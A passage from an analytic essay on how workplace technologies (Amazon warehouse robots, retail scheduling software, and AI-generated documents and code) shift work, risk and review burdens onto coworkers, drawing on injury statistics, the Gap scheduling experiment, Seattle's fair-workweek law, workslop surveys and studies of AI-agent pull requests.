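Reveal found a similar gap in Amazon's picking quotas. Pickers in traditional warehouses had to grab and scan about 100 items an hour, while those in robotic ones had to reach as many as 400, according to Carrier Management (2020). In a 2015 hazard letter about a robotic Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited repeated bending at the waist, repeated exertion and standing throughout shifts of up to ten hours.

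If a picker walks less but has to handle four times as many items, that is work intensification, because the same job gets both the saving and the extra load. The injury records cannot show whether other roles were affected as well. The main estimates cover whole warehouses and don't separate pickers from packers or the people who clear faults.

Robotic warehouses may also differ from conventional ones in size, age, products and staff turnover. Whether or not it has robots, a warehouse that handles small items will probably have fewer injuries from heavy lifting and more from repetitive movements. Comparing one warehouse before and after the robots arrive removes some of these differences. OnLabor, a labour law blog, cites Reveal's finding of safety problems at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, where injuries rose after the company introduced robots. But a warehouse's quotas and staff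 can change at the same time as its machinery.

Amazon disputes that its robots make work more dangerous. Its 2022 data showed lower rates at robotic sites than at others, both for all recordable injuries and for those that caused missed work. Recordable injuries need more than basic first aid, so they include many that lead only to light duty. Amazon's figures therefore conflict with the earlier research on non-severe injuries, and the definition of "severe" cannot explain the conflict. The company may have made its robotic sites safer after 2020, or its remaining conventional sites may have been doing different work. A simple comparison of averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

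### The Senate investigation

The pace of work was also the central issue in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a December report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The 18-month investigation found that Amazon recorded 30 per cent more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fosters Unsafe Warehouses, Sanders Investigation Finds* (2024).

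Hadero (2024), in *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that the committee also obtained internal documents showing that at least two of Amazon's own studies had found a relationship between speed and injuries. The ABC News copy of the story describes one of them, Project Soteria, which in 2020 examined two temporary pandemic policies. These policies gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining them for missing speed requirements. The study found that both reduced the risk of injury and recommended making them permanent. According to the documents, Amazon's leaders refused because this might "negatively impact" productivity.

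Project Soteria concerned a change in management rules, so if pausing discipline made work safer, Amazon could reduce injuries without removing any robots. But both policies ran during the pandemic, when much else about warehouse work was changing.

Amazon called the report's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and its data selective and outdated. It argued that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen along with productivity, and that they had not. This is a reasonable objection to a crude version of the claim, but the company-wide trend doesn't show how many injuries there would have been at a slower pace. Amazon also says it has spent more than $2.5 billion on safety since 2019, which could have reduced injuries while a faster pace increased them.

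### Injury figures for 2025

Employers in American warehousing and storage reported 72,800 injuries and illnesses in 2025, down 5.5 per cent from 77,000 in 2024, according to the latest official estimates in Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). Cases among couriers and messengers rose by 11.4 per cent to 75,200. These counts also depend on how many people worked in each industry.

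Amazon reported a larger improvement in its own American warehousing operations, where the recordable injury rate fell by 16 per cent in 2025 and by 39 per cent over six years. The rate of injuries that led to lost working time did not change in 2025 but fell by 79 per cent over the six years.

Injuries that caused people to miss work may have fallen much more because severe injuries became rarer, because Amazon put more injured people on light duty, or both. Strains, sprains and similar conditions still made up more than half of its recordable injuries worldwide, although their rate had fallen by 43 per cent. Amazon credits its assistive robots with some of this progress. Robin and Cardinal lift and sort packages, and Proteus moves heavy carts that employees would otherwise push or pull. If these machines work as Amazon describes, they may make some jobs later in the process easier.

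*Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a critic of Amazon, analysed the injury data the company submitted to OSHA for 2024. It calculated that Amazon's injury rate was more than 80 per cent above the company's goal, which was to halve the rate by 2025, and that its serious injury rate was nearly twice that of other warehouse employers. It also found that 38 per cent of Amazon's American workers were at sites where the recordable injury rate had risen since 2023. Much of this is compatible with Amazon's account, because a company can improve quickly and still be more dangerous than its competitors.

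None of these figures for 2024 and 2025 compares robotic sites with conventional ones, so they cannot show whether the pattern that Ravindran and colleagues found up to 2020 has continued.

### Robots without higher quotas

Kowalski found no significant differences in productivity standards or actual productivity between Sigma's robotic warehouses and its other warehouses. This makes Sigma a useful contrast with Amazon, where the effects of robots are hard to separate from those of the pace of work.

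His survey covered 1,506 hourly workers in 16 warehouses in 2022 and 2023. Five warehouses used robots, six used conveyor belts and five used hand-pulled carts. All 16 belonged to the same company, handled the same products and followed the same procedures, and building size was not significantly related to which technology a warehouse used. Sigma's robots included the goods-to-person kind and mobile robots that travel with pickers or carry goods between them. Gutelius and Theodore reviewed both kinds of robot in *The Future of Warehouse Work*, their 2019 report on the American logistics industry.

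Kowalski measured physical demands by asking workers whether they had enough energy left after work to do what they wanted. After adjusting for differences between workers and sites, he found no significant difference in these demands between robotic and cart warehouses. However, workers in robotic warehouses reported less control, support and job security.

| Measure | Average with carts | Average with robots | Adjusted difference, on a scale of 0 to 1 |
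|---|---|---|---|
| Control over decisions, 1 to 5 | 3.47 | 3.26 | −0.066 |
| Job security, 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.58 | −0.069 |
| Support from coworkers, 0 to 5 | 3.09 | 3.14 | −0.048 |
| Job satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 6.84 | 6.94 | −0.062 |

All four adjusted differences are statistically significant, but those for control and job security are more convincing because both were lower in the robotic warehouses even before adjustment. Satisfaction and support from coworkers were slightly higher there at first, and became lower only after Kowalski adjusted for factors such as when each warehouse took the survey and whether it had taken part in a trial of worker committees. With five robotic warehouses and five that used carts, such adjustments depend on very few sites.

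The goods-to-person robots also seemed harder to work with than the mobile ones. People who used them reported higher physical demands, less support from coworkers and less job security. Mobile robots let pickers move around the warehouse, while goods-to-person robots keep them at one station. Conveyor belts produced results similar to those for robots as a whole, so staying at one station may wear people down more than working with robots does.

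Studies based on interviews and observation found similar effects. According to Kowalski, Delfanti's 2021 book on Amazon, *The Warehouse*, found that workers were ambivalent about robots that fetched the shelves. The robots spared them excessive walking but left them confined, mentally drained, isolated and sore from making the same few movements every day. In a 2023 comparison of eight warehouses, Berkers and colleagues found that workers depended on robots to set the pace and place of their work. In 2020, Struna and Reese described Amazon workers whose stations were so far apart that they struggled to hold a conversation.

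This research mainly concerns changes within the pickers' own jobs. The loss of contact may also affect their colleagues, since a picker who cannot leave a station cannot go over to help them. At Sigma, employees gave lower ratings for coworker support whether or not they used the robots, including employees in other departments. Kowalski suggests that employees elsewhere may see colleagues at the robot stations as out of reach. This is an effect on coworkers, but it is not evidence that anyone gave them extra tasks.

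### Do packers get more to do?

Faster picking creates more work for packers only if more goods reach them. Suppose a warehouse has 12 pickers who each send the packers 100 items an hour, or 1,200 in total. If robots raise each picker's rate to 400, three pickers can supply the same 1,200 items, and the packers' workload stays the same. But if the company keeps all 12 pickers and has enough orders, the packers receive 4,800 items an hour. The packing department then needs four times the staff or equipment, or the packers have to work faster.

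In the second case, the robots have moved the bottleneck from one role to another. A manager can prevent a backlog by moving people to packing, provided the warehouse gets its staffing right. However, *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that an AI scheduling system at Amazon caused trouble with managers. Companies can also automate the packing. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a fulfilment centre in Kent that uses packing technology and robots called Hercules.

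Kowalski's survey offers a small clue about how workload differs between roles. He asked workers whether their jobs required very hard work and left them enough time. Pickers and restockers reported higher demands than workers in other roles in the cart warehouses, but lower demands than workers in other roles in the robotic warehouses. The robots may have shifted pressure to other departments, or they may only have relieved the people who used them.

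The second explanation seems more likely at Sigma. Average demands were no higher in the robotic warehouses than in the cart ones, and output was about the same, so there is no clear sign that packers had more goods to handle. But the comparison grouped shipping with receiving, bulk goods and support staff, so a heavier load in one department might not show up in the average. Packing times and queues from before and after the robots arrived would be much better evidence.

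### The people who clear the faults

Fault clearing is a clearer example of shifted work because the robots create it and someone other than the picker at the station does it. It also shifts risk, since most workers no longer walk among the shelves, but someone has to go in among the moving robots whenever an item falls or traffic jams up.

Researchers have rarely studied the job. Most public information about it comes from journalists and company tours, which can show that the work exists but not how long it takes or how often it interrupts people. Kowalski reviews broader research on industrial robots, which has found that people who tend the machines become responsible for malfunctions, and that robots are more stressful to work with when their next move is hard to predict.

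Suppose a fallen item stops the robots that serve six pickers, and a fault clearer takes four minutes to remove it. The pickers could lose up to 24 minutes of working time between them, which a record of the repair alone would miss. If their hourly quota stayed the same, they might also have to work faster afterward to meet it.

Clearing faults can still be a good job. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (October 2026) reported that workers at Amazon's Tracy warehouse were moving into technical roles while hundreds of robots did repetitive tasks. Amazon also runs a robotics apprenticeship. A trained technician with time set aside for faults is in a very different position from the kitchen staff in Sønderborg, who had to rescue robots while getting meals to patients. But a warehouse with one technician per shift may still rely on stowers or floor staff when several robots stop at once, and that help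 is easy to leave out of the cost of the robots.

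## Who bears the cost when software writes the work schedule?

Scheduling software assigns shifts using a forecast of how busy the business will be. Shops and restaurants buy it to avoid paying idle staff and to spare managers from writing the schedule by hand. But forecasts are often wrong, so much of what the software shifts between people is the risk of a late change rather than tasks. When a schedule changes at short notice, somebody loses pay, rearranges childcare, covers a shift or rewrites the schedule.

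### From forecast to shifts

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how retailers usually schedule staff. The finance department takes the store's sales or customer numbers from the same week last year and uses a formula to adjust them for business trends and the weather. A second formula converts the expected sales into hours of labour. The scheduling program assigns those hours to full-time employees first, then divides the rest among part-timers according to when they have said they can work. Together, part-timers usually offer more hours than the store needs, so the program gives many of them only a few hours each.

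In its simplest form, the program looks for the cheapest set of shifts that puts enough people on the shop floor:

minimise: hourly wage × total paid hours

subject to: staff on duty in each hour ≥ expected customers in that hour ÷ customers one person can serve

Further constraints rule out shifts when an employee is unavailable or that would break the law.

A hypothetical shop is open from 10 am to 6 pm, pays everyone $15 an hour and needs one worker for every 10 customers an hour. The forecast is 10 customers an hour until noon, 30 from noon to 3 pm and 20 from 3 pm until closing. The shop therefore needs one worker, then three, then two.

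| Schedule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works all day | 10–6 | 10–6 | 10–6 | 24 |
| Matched to the forecast | 10–6 | 12–6 | 12–3 | 17 |
| After a late change | 10–6 | 12–3 | 12–3 | 14 |

Matching staff to the forecast saves seven paid hours, or $105, though Chloe now has to travel in for a three-hour shift. Two days beforehand, the weather forecast changes to rain. The program now expects only ten customers an hour after 3 pm, so it cuts Ben's shift in half. The shop saves another $45, which comes out of Ben's pay.

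Both savings came out of the employees' pay, but they knew about the first early enough to look for other work. They learned of the second too late for that, and if Ben has booked a childminder until six, the childminder may still expect to be paid. The formula counts both savings the same way because it doesn't account for how much notice employees get.

### Who absorbs a late change

If it doesn't rain, Ana has to serve 20 customers an hour alone, which is work intensification, unless the manager persuades Ben or Chloe to stay and absorb the change instead. They may be unable to stay because of another job. At the clothing retailer Gap, where Williams and colleagues did their research, 49 per cent of the part-time staff who answered a survey had a second job.

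An app can move the job of finding cover for a shift from the manager to the staff. In the Gap stores that used one, colleagues picked up 72 per cent of shifts posted at least a week ahead, but only 30 per cent of those posted less than 24 hours ahead. When nobody took a shift they had posted, 71 per cent of survey respondents said they had worked it themselves. The app still gave people more say over their hours, and 62 per cent of part-timers used it to post or pick up a shift.

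The store manager is the deploying user, since writing the schedule was the manager's task, but often has to repair the software's schedule. Gap's program, Personnel Management (PM), treated employees as interchangeable, without accounting for their skills, and managers could not simply copy a good schedule into the next week. "I wish PM would remember who I'm plugging in where," one manager said. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research at a different retailer, where managers edited 70 per cent of the schedules. Vendors had promised to free up managers' time, but the hours spent on these repairs must be subtracted from any time saved.

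Hospital wards face a similar problem, but it is much less clear how much time nurse managers spend correcting automated schedules. Fairwork (2025), a project that rates working conditions, describes software that approves a healthcare worker for a shift, notifies the worker and the medical facility, and later sends the pay cheque. This takes over much of the administration, but if the worker doesn't turn up, someone at the facility still has to look after the patients.

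Hsu (2026) reports in *Missed shifts were costly to this McDonald's* that unexpected absences can also cost employers tens of thousands of dollars a month. Workers at the restaurant could use an app that helped with last-minute transport, food and childcare. People miss shifts for many reasons unrelated to software, but a late schedule change leaves them less time to arrange a lift or a babysitter.

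### Starbucks in 2014

Scheduling software became a public controversy in August 2014, when the New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* profiled Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old Starbucks barista in San Diego. She earned $9 an hour, had a three-hour commute and was raising a four-year-old son alone. She rarely knew her schedule more than three days before the week began, so she repeatedly had to find childcare at short notice.

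Kronos's software used sales patterns and other data to decide which of Starbucks' 130,000 baristas to call in, where and when. "It's like magic," a Kronos vice president said in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *How Software Turns Low-Wage Work Into Constant Chaos* (2014).

Starbucks quickly promised to curb "clopening", in which the same person closes the store late at night and opens it early the next morning, and to change the software to give managers more say, according to RetailWire's *Starbucks moderates ‘clopening’ practices*. Pillar (2015), the editor of a retail technology magazine, complained that the newspaper had blamed the software for Starbucks' failure to manage its controls. Pillar had been hearing the software vendors' side from their executives. But Starbucks' remedy also implied that the same kind of program could produce better schedules with different settings.

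### Nine months in 28 Gap stores

The Gap experiment tested whether a retailer could give staff steadier hours without losing money. It ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Williams and colleagues randomly assigned 25 of the stores and kept three pilot stores in the treatment group, for a total of 19 treatment stores and nine controls.

Just before the experiment, Gap had introduced two changes in all its American stores. Managers had to publish schedules two weeks ahead and could no longer use on-call shifts, which they had been able to cancel a few hours before the start. The control stores followed both rules too, so the experiment measured only what five further practices added:

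- an app for swapping shifts
- standard start and end times across the store
- more consistent days and times for each employee
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- extra staff at chosen times, in 13 of the 19 treatment stores

Gap's software kept producing schedules as before, but managers who followed the new practices overrode part or all of its output more than half the time.

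The report estimated that median sales rose by 7 per cent, and sales per hour of labour by 5 per cent, or $6.20. Over 35 weeks, this came to about $2.9 million in extra revenue, against roughly $31,200 for the additional staff. The $2.9 million is revenue rather than profit, and the $31,200 leaves out the time managers spent on the changes. In later estimates from the same experiment, sales rose by only 3.2 per cent, but labour fell by 1.8 per cent, so productivity still rose by 5.1 per cent.

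The practices were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of steadier hours from that of having an extra person on the shop floor at the right time. But the stores sold more with less labour overall, so the higher sales did not come simply from adding staff. Williams and colleagues think employees' experience was one likely reason. Fewer of the longer-serving employees left, although overall staff turnover did not fall.

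The schedules improved only modestly. When the new practices were in force, 41 per cent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes off the published schedule, compared with 46 per cent otherwise. Employees had more consistent shifts but slightly fewer scheduled hours, averaging 16.6 a week instead of 17.7. About half of the part-timers surveyed wanted more work, so some of them may have had steadier hours but lower pay.

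The 77 part-timers in the core group did gain hours, from an average of 21 scheduled hours a week to 25. Initial analyses found that the extra hours did not come from their colleagues. But improving only some workers' schedules could still lead others to leave. Nordqvist (2026), in *Workers with worse shifts than their colleagues were more likely to leave*, reports on a Harvard Business School working paper covering about 167,000 shifts at nine restaurants. The paper found that people with poor schedules were more likely to leave if their colleagues had better ones than if everyone's were poor.

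Many Gap managers also benefited. One at a medium-sized store said that writing the schedule used to take three or four hours and now took an hour and a half. Another, at a large store, said the time had fallen from three days to four hours. These are individual estimates, since nobody routinely recorded the time, but they suggest that a stable schedule also needs fewer corrections.

### What store managers could not change

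Changes in the number of customers explained only 30 per cent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters, which often changed its plans after they had published the schedule.

Deliveries caused the most trouble for some stores. One manager expected 250 boxes and got 11. When more boxes arrived than planned, or on a different day, someone had to come in to unpack them, often at night. Promotions also moved at short notice, and one store changed its window three times in a week. Staff had to replace signs and move stock before opening, so they had to put off returning clothes to the shelves.

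Visits by senior managers also caused disruption. One store got four days' notice and added between 100 and 150 hours of work to prepare. Another spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never took place.

Store managers could not set their own labour budgets either. If a store went over budget, an email to the whole district highlighted it in red. Some managers kept their sales staff's hours steadier by doing extra work themselves instead of making late changes to the schedule. One manager told Williams and colleagues about doing a 2 am job alone because it was too much to ask of the sales staff.

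The managers had an obvious reason to blame headquarters, and some changes came from staff who fell ill or had exams. The interviews cannot show what share of the changes each cause produced. But the managers' complaints fit the payroll data, which show that fluctuating customer numbers could not explain most of the variation.

### Unpredictable hours and health

Workers whose shifts change may be harmed in ways that payroll records don't show. The Shift Project, a research group at Harvard, surveys hourly workers in shops and restaurants. *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being*, by its co-directors, Schneider and Harknett, describes unstable hours as part of a transfer of risk from firms to workers. Their research linked such hours to psychological distress, poor sleep and unhappiness.

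Children may also be affected. Harknett and Schneider (2020), in *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health*, link parents' unstable schedules to more complicated, informal childcare and to behavioural problems in young children. The Shift Project (2026) summarises two more studies. In one, parents with precarious schedules generally reported more stress and less time with their children, although the effects depended on which aspect of the schedule was poor. In the other, children whose parents had unpredictable hours had more wheezing and more emergency visits for asthma.

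These are mostly correlations. Jobs with unpredictable hours also tend to pay badly, and low pay could cause some of the same problems. The surveys don't compare employers that use scheduling software with similar ones that don't, so they are evidence about unstable hours rather than about any added effect of the software.

### Seattle's fair-workweek law

A law that changes schedules in one city makes it easier to separate the effects of schedules from the effects of low pay. Since 2017, Seattle has required large retail and food-service employers to give two weeks' notice of schedules. They must also pay extra if they change a schedule afterwards or leave less than ten hours between shifts. Employers covered by the law therefore have to pay for the kind of late changes that the program in the invented shop could make for free.

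In *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) surveyed workers before the law took effect and for two years afterwards. They compared changes in Seattle with changes among workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. The first survey included 754 workers in Seattle and 5,394 elsewhere.

| Share of workers reporting | Estimated effect of the law, percentage points |
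|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | +11 |
| Late changes without extra pay | −13 |
| Good or very good sleep | +11 |
| Being very or pretty happy | +7 |
| At least one material hardship, such as going hungry or struggling with bills | −10 |
| Psychological distress | No significant effect |

Comparing workers at the same companies is a strength, but CLEAR's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, a review for the US Labor Department, notes that the study was not randomized and relied on people's own reports. The effects were smaller when the comparison group was workers just outside Seattle. This may be because the law also influenced nearby stores, or because the wider comparison exaggerated its effects.

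Harknett and colleagues also estimated that eliminating all six kinds of unpredictability they measured would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31 to 80 per cent. This estimate goes far beyond the evidence, because the law reduced the average number of kinds each worker faced by only half of one, from nearly three. The method also assumes that the law affected workers only by making schedules more predictable, but the extra pay it requires could have reduced hardship directly.

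Compliance was patchy. Two years after the law took effect, more than 40 per cent of covered workers in Seattle still had less than two weeks' notice. In Oregon, which passed a similar law, interviews with 75 workers found that they had more notice and more rest between shifts, but their schedules still changed at the last minute without compensation. The Shift Project's more recent analysis of Los Angeles County found that a law for retail workers significantly reduced last-minute scheduling.

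New York City's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025) alleges that the company violated the city's fair-workweek law more than 500,000 times at over 300 locations, including through unpredictable schedules and arbitrary cuts to hours. Starbucks agreed to pay about $35 million to more than 15,000 workers and $3.4 million in penalties, and to comply with the law in future, according to the Associated Press' *Starbucks to settle with over 15,000 New York City workers* (2025). The settlement came 11 years after Starbucks promised to change its software, but it does not establish whether the software caused the violations.

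### Software or staffing budget?

A defender of the software can argue that employers were holding down payroll costs long before it existed, and that tight staffing budgets make hours unstable whoever writes the schedule. On this view, the program only carries out management's target. An employer that wanted steadier hours could add stability as a constraint in the same program.

The Gap experiment supports the first part of this argument. Hours became steadier although the program had not changed, and much of the remaining instability came from deliveries, promotions and budgets. But the program also spread hours thinly, did not account for skills and made a stable schedule harder to write, so managers had to work against it.

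In the experiment, managers made schedules more stable by hand, so it did not test software with stability built in. The closest evidence comes from two rules that Gap applied everywhere. To end on-call shifts, the company changed the software so that managers could not enter them, and the practice stopped immediately. The rule requiring two weeks' notice depended on managers, who took longer to adapt. Three stores where managers kept leaving rarely met it, and Gap cut the notice period to ten days when the study ended.

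In the invented shop, a four-hour minimum shift would keep Chloe until 4 pm and bring the total to 18 paid hours, one more than the cheapest schedule but six fewer than having everyone work all day. If the program also could not cut a published shift, Ben would keep his six hours when the forecast changed to rain. The shop would then pay for 18 hours instead of 14, so bearing the risk of a quiet afternoon would cost the employer $60.

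Such a constraint would still let headquarters move a promotion or send a delivery early. Lambert, one of the Gap researchers, argued in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Vision 2020* (2020) that policies should aim to change the behaviour of frontline managers, because they schedule employees. But a manager who can't change a published shift still has to get an early delivery unpacked, either by giving more work to the staff already scheduled or by unpacking it alone at 2 am.

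## How much checking and repair does AI-generated work leave to colleagues?

Scheduling software mostly shifts the risk of a late change onto coworkers, while AI that writes documents and code shifts something closer to ordinary work. The deploying user usually sends the AI's output to a coworker, who has to read it, check it and correct any mistakes. Offices rarely record how long this takes. Software projects keep better records, because many of them log every proposed change and every comment on it.

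### Quick to write, slow to check

AI cuts the time it takes to produce a report or a piece of code, but not always the time it takes to check one. Suppose a software team finishes ten changes a day, and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing each, or five hours in total. With AI, the team finishes 20 changes a day, which would take ten hours to review. If the reviewer still has only five hours, the backlog grows by ten changes a day. The reviewer could keep up by spending 15 minutes on each change, but would probably miss more mistakes. Or a second colleague could help, giving up five hours of other work each day.

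Senders could spare colleagues some of this checking and repair by reviewing the work first, but they often don't. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. They also describe how the consulting firm Deloitte Australia apologised for multiple AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the Australian government.

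AI also makes poor work harder to spot. Readers used to take fluent prose, a clear structure and the right technical terms as signs that the writer had taken some care. Writers can now get all three from a language model with almost no effort, so a reader may read several pages before noticing a problem.

### The workslop survey

The word "workslop" comes from a September 2025 Harvard Business Review article by researchers from the Stanford Social Media Lab and BetterUp Labs, which is part of a company that sells coaching. They wrote that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

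The researchers surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the past month. These workers reported spending an average of one hour and 56 minutes on each instance. About half of all respondents thought less of the senders' creativity, ability and reliability.

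The largest share of the workslop, 40 per cent, came from coworkers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Another 18 per cent went from staff to their managers, and 16 per cent from managers to their staff. People may find it hard to send work back to a manager. One project manager quoted by Fortune (2025) felt uncomfortable asking a supervisor to redo poor AI-generated work, and instead redid it and fell behind on other projects.

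The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month, and at more than $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 employees. These figures are consistent only if the $186 is the cost per person who received workslop. If it were the cost per employee, as some have reported, the organisation would lose more than $22 million a year.

### How reliable are two hours?

The survey depended on people's memories, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Respondents estimated that 15.4 per cent of the work they received was workslop. A related paper on 962 American desk workers, *Workslop*, found that recipients spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. At nearly two hours per incident, that is fewer than two incidents a month. If two incidents made up 15 per cent of the work a person received, that person would receive only about 13 pieces of work a month, which seems too few for most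 office jobs. When respondents estimated the time an incident took, they may have been thinking of one bad enough to remember.

Recipients also had to guess whether the sender had used AI. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) quotes the question, which asked about work "that you believe is AI-generated" and that looked complete but was unhelpful, low quality or apparently lacking in effort. Recipients could therefore blame AI for a poor document that a colleague had written unaided.

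Collins mainly objects that the survey did not compare AI-generated work with what people would have received without AI. He says he would spend more than two hours a month fixing poor work by humans, and that people who send bad AI work might have sent bad work anyway. The survey's questions covered poor AI-generated work but not good AI-generated work or the time it saved. Collins suspects that some respondents answered carelessly, because 10 per cent said receiving workslop made them think a colleague was more capable or trustworthy.

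Alex Liebscher of BetterUp, one of the researchers, later told the journalist Katie Jacobs that each instance took about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. This is presumably another estimate by the recipients, but if it is right, they would have spent more than 80 per cent of the two hours fixing the colleague's work anyway. Counting only the extra 20 minutes, the annual cost to an organisation of 10,000 people would fall from $9 million to about $1.6 million.

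BetterUp, which sponsored the research, also has a commercial interest in the problem. One of its infographics presents workslop as a failure of leadership and advertises the company's platform as the solution. Its chief executive also co-wrote the researchers' follow-up article. The data may still be sound, but these ties are a reason to want the result confirmed by someone who isn't selling a remedy.

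Senders' answers are better evidence that workslop is common, because senders know whether they used AI. In the follow-up, *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) report that 53 per cent of respondents admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low effort or low quality at least some of the time. Axios had earlier reported a figure of 18 per cent among people who used AI at work, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the researchers counted occasional lapses. Neither figure measures how much time recipients lost.

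### When is it wrong to send workslop?

de Fine Licht (2026) argues in *AI Workslop* that it is often unfair to call senders lazy when they save time by leaving work to a colleague. Shirking means withholding effort, whereas workslop is defined by the quality of the output and the use of AI. The same hollow report could come from someone who made no effort or someone who tried hard but lacked the time or knowledge to do better.

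He argues that sending workslop is wrong when it adds a substantial burden to others that the sender could have prevented without excessive sacrifice. He considers it permissible if the harm is minor or unavoidable, or if a team has agreed to treat AI drafts as rough starting points. In rare cases it may even be required, as the least harmful way to prevent something worse, such as severe burnout. But clients and patients have not agreed to receive rough drafts, so a doctor's exhaustion would not justify careless AI-written clinical notes.

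The requirement that the burden be new is the moral version of Collins's objection. If a colleague's report would have taken 96 minutes to repair when written without AI, and the AI version takes 116, AI has added only 20 minutes of work.

De Fine Licht also argues that a sender's gain does not cancel out a colleague's loss. In his example, a worker saves 30 minutes by sending AI output largely unreviewed and a colleague loses an hour, so the two lose time overall. If the sender instead saved an hour and the colleague lost 30 minutes, someone who judges actions only by their total consequences could approve, and de Fine Licht acknowledges that such a view gives equal weight to equal harms and benefits. He holds that the reason against harming someone is generally stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit, so saving the sender time would not normally justify the colleague's loss.

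He holds managers more responsible than workers, because managers set the deadlines, decide whether to reward speed or substance, and choose who does the checking. Niederhoffer and her co-authors also blame management, and found that 41 per cent of employees had leaders who encouraged them to use AI but gave no detailed instructions. But a worker who could easily have read a report before sending it is still partly responsible for the result.

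### Copilot and the core developers

Records from software projects show more than a survey can. A developer proposes a change to a program by submitting a *pull request*. Someone else reviews it, may ask for revisions, and then merges it into the program or rejects it. In open-source projects, whose code is public, anyone can submit a pull request, but a small group of experienced maintainers does most of the reviewing.

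Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied what happened to this group after GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, launched as a preview in June 2021. The preview officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with projects in languages such as C and Java, from a year before the launch to a year after it. They analysed 2,755 projects and 1,699 contributors.

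Based on the comparison, projects in the supported languages had an estimated 17.7 per cent more added lines of code and 4.3 per cent more pull requests than they would have had otherwise. Each pull request also needed 2.4 per cent more revisions after submission.

With Copilot, the least active quarter of contributors submitted 17.7 per cent more pull requests. The most active quarter, whom Xu and colleagues call core contributors, reviewed 6.5 per cent more pull requests but made 19 per cent fewer commits (saved changes to the code). This pattern is consistent with Copilot helping newcomers to write more code and leaving experienced developers to check it.

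The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the drop in core contributors' own output. Xu and colleagues calculate that each core contributor reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. That is about 16 fewer commits for every extra review, and a review rarely takes as long as 16 commits. Core contributors may have written less code for other reasons, such as moving to new projects.

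Some of the drop could also be a statistical effect. The researchers identified core contributors by how much they had done before Copilot arrived. People picked for an unusually busy year tend to do less the next year, and people picked for a quiet year tend to do more. Comparing core contributors in supported languages with core contributors in other languages would account for this, but it isn't clear from the paper's equations that the researchers made that comparison.

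The researchers also could not see who used Copilot, so they inferred it from the programming language and from Microsoft staff's early access. The increase in reviewing is plausible but modest, and in the main analysis it was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than most researchers use.

### When an AI agent writes the whole change

The 2021 version of Copilot suggested code to a person, but an AI agent can write an entire change and submit the pull request itself. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

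Software projects reject many of the pull requests that AI agents write. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 completed pull requests by agents in popular projects, of which 6,774 (61 per cent) were merged. Earlier studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than humans'. One of these studies compared pull requests made using Claude Code with ones the same people had written themselves for the same projects, and the AI-generated ones were still accepted less often.

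Rejected pull requests don't always take much of a reviewer's time. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests by agents and found that 228 (38 per cent) had received no meaningful human attention. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 28.3 per cent of agents' pull requests almost immediately. Much of the reviewing work must therefore come from pull requests that are neither ignored nor quickly merged, which need discussion and revision.

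Sometimes a reviewer explains what is wrong and the agent never responds. *Early-Stage Prediction* calls this "ghosting" and gives a rate of 3.8 per cent among rejected pull requests that had received human feedback, though it also gives a figure of 10 per cent. Reviewers can also waste time on changes that were never meant to be used. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found seven reasons for rejection that applied only to agents' work, including that somebody had submitted the change just to try out the agent.

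Reviewing AI-generated code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A round can be a one-line question or an afternoon's work, so 11.8 per cent more rounds doesn't necessarily mean 11.8 per cent more hours. The paper also cites research suggesting that people reviewing an agent's code often steer the agent instead of assessing the code independently.

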